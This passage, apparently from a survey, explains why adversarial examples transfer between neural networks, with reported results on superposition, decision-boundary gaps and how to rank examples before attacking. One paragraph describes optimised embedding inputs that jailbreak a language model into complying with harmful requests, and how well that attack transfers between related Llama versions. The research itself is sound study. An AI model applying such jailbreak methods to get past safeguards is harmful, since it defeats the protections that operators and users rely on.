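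*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another reason why networks have such weaknesses. A network may represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition, and the directions for different features must then overlap. An attacker can raise one feature by slightly raising many others that overlap with it, which is the dot-product argument of 2014 applied to features instead of pixels. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target feature, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target feature rises by 0.5.

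In small models with 100 features and 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made the models more fragile and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real network, they could measure superposition only indirectly. None of these experiments tested transfer. Superposition would explain transfer only if separately trained networks overlap their features in similar ways.

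### How far apart the boundaries are

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* takes a more direct approach than the theory of shared features by measuring how far apart models' decision boundaries lie. It compares logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network on MNIST. From each test digit, Tramèr and colleagues moved in straight lines toward three inputs: the nearest test digit of another class, an adversarial example, and a random input that the source model put in another class. They recorded where each model's answer changed along each line.

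For most pairs of models, on all three kinds of line, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary. Along a neural network's adversarial direction, its boundary was on average 1.64 away in Euclidean distance, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of about 2 would therefore typically cross both, and the attacks used 5. When the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63, still far too small to stop an attack of that size. Examples built on the SVM were an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction.

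This measurement requires no assumptions about the shape of the boundaries. Two identical networks with highly curved boundaries would have a gap of zero, and every adversarial example would transfer between them. Liu and colleagues compared boundaries in a similar way in their ImageNet plot.

This kind of closeness can also explain the broad regions of adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues had derived from linearity. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many dimensions these regions have by looking for mutually orthogonal perturbations that all fool the same model. If the loss is nearly linear, a perturbation works when its component along the gradient is long enough. Suppose a step of 1.25 along the gradient would fool the model and perturbations can have a length of up to 5. Each perturbation then needs a cosine of at least 0.25 with the gradient, and at most 1/0.25², or 16,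 mutually orthogonal perturbations can meet this condition.

Between two fully connected networks on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 adversarial directions on the source, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions, with length 5, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, they found about 15 directions on the source, and only 2 transferred. They took the large number of directions as further evidence that networks behave too linearly. But it is better evidence about the source, whose gradient they used to find the directions, than about the target. A wide range of directions can transfer if the target's boundary lies only a little beyond the source's in those directions.

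Another of their experiments counts against linearity as the cause of transfer. They searched for adversarial examples only within the linear piece of the network that contained the clean digit, where its class scores are exactly linear. The search succeeded for 93% of digits, but only 17% of the examples transferred, compared with 95% of those made with a single step along the gradient. This is probably because the search finds small perturbations that stop just past the source model's decision boundary, before reaching the target model's.

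### Shared pixels and separate representations

Both accounts, like the linear explanation, assume that the two models receive the same kind of input. A perturbation that brightens pixel 300 does so for both models, so we can meaningfully compare w₁ · η with w₂ · η. The networks' hidden units don't correspond in this way, and unit 300 of one network is unrelated to unit 300 of another.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why some attacks do not transfer by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its hidden units. Suppose one network has hidden units u and v and computes 2u − v. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order and also computes 2u − v. Any change to the image affects both outputs equally. But adding 0.1 directly to each network's first hidden unit raises the first network's output by 0.2 and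 lowers the second's by 0.1.

The general proof compares two networks that compute the same function. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of x. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) with weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. Perturbing the image therefore harms both equally. Adding the same perturbation δ to each representation, however, changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, the harm to the second equals the harm to the first times the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. With 512 hidden dimensions, this cosine is typically about 0.035 in size, and the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

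Gupta and colleagues tested ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights, each about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they were not built on. Perturbations of an internal layer still fooled the source network but transferred far less often, and they transferred best at the first layer tried. The budgets were 0.25 to 1.0 in maximum norm, so the pixel result concerns large perturbations.

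Gupta and colleagues also optimised a sequence of vectors, fed directly into a language model in place of words, to make it comply with harmful requests. The attack mostly failed on independently developed models, but it often worked between versions of a single Llama model that they had trained further on different data. The average cosine between the internal representations of these versions was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models. Attacks on representations can therefore transfer if the representations line up. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the proof is idealised.

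The two networks in the proof have different weights at the last layer but identical input gradients everywhere, so all adversarial images transfer between them. For deep networks, then, the claim that models learn similar weights makes sense only as a claim about how the output depends on the pixels. An attacker can still use the source model's internal features as a guide. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that targeted attacks transferred better when they aimed at intermediate features than at the final class scores. But those attacks change the image, so both models receive the same perturbation.

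### Can an attacker predict whether one example will transfer?

It is hard to tell from one model whether a given adversarial example will fool another, even when the two have the same design and training data. An attacker could tell if the models were nearly the same function of the pixels. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained a convolutional network on MNIST and built 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits. They tested all 100,000 on 100 other networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. The average example fooled 8% of these networks. With VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, the average example fooled 36%.

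These rates are low partly because the attack leaves each example very close to the source's decision boundary. If other networks' boundaries were scattered evenly on both sides of the source's, about half of such examples would transfer. The actual rates are lower, probably because the attack picks directions in which the source's boundary is unusually close, and the other networks' boundaries tend to lie further out in those directions.

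Katzir and Elovici built matching sets of CIFAR-10 examples on two source networks that differed only in their starting weights, using the same attack settings. Matching examples had the same result against a given target 80% of the time, largely because many examples failed whichever source they came from. Among examples that fooled at least one target, agreement was 27%. Success against one type of model was also a weak predictor of success against another. On MNIST, examples tested on both random forests and convolutional networks fooled the forests 74% of the time, but the correlation between an example's success on the two types of model was only 0.24.

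Whether an adversarial example transfers depends partly on the image it was built from. On MNIST, transfer varied much less among the 100 examples built from one digit (a standard deviation of 0.02) than across all the examples (0.18), so the choice of image matters more than the choice of perturbation. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also reports a large effect of image choice, on a set of 19,025 images. With an iterative attack on one pair of networks, transfer averaged 67.2% over random selections of 1,000 images, 86.0% over selections from the most fragile tenth of the images, and 52.6% over selections from the hardest tenth. Even the random selections ranged from 61.7% to 74.0%, so two papers can report noticeably different rates for the same attack and the same networks.

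An attacker can exploit this by choosing which examples to send. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit, Elovici and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who risks detection with every attempt, and proposed ranking the examples by expected success before trying any on the target. Ranking improves the odds but doesn't guarantee that any one example will work, and Katzir and Elovici were concerned with attackers who need certainty. They argued that even an 80% chance of success would not be enough for someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, who has only one attempt.
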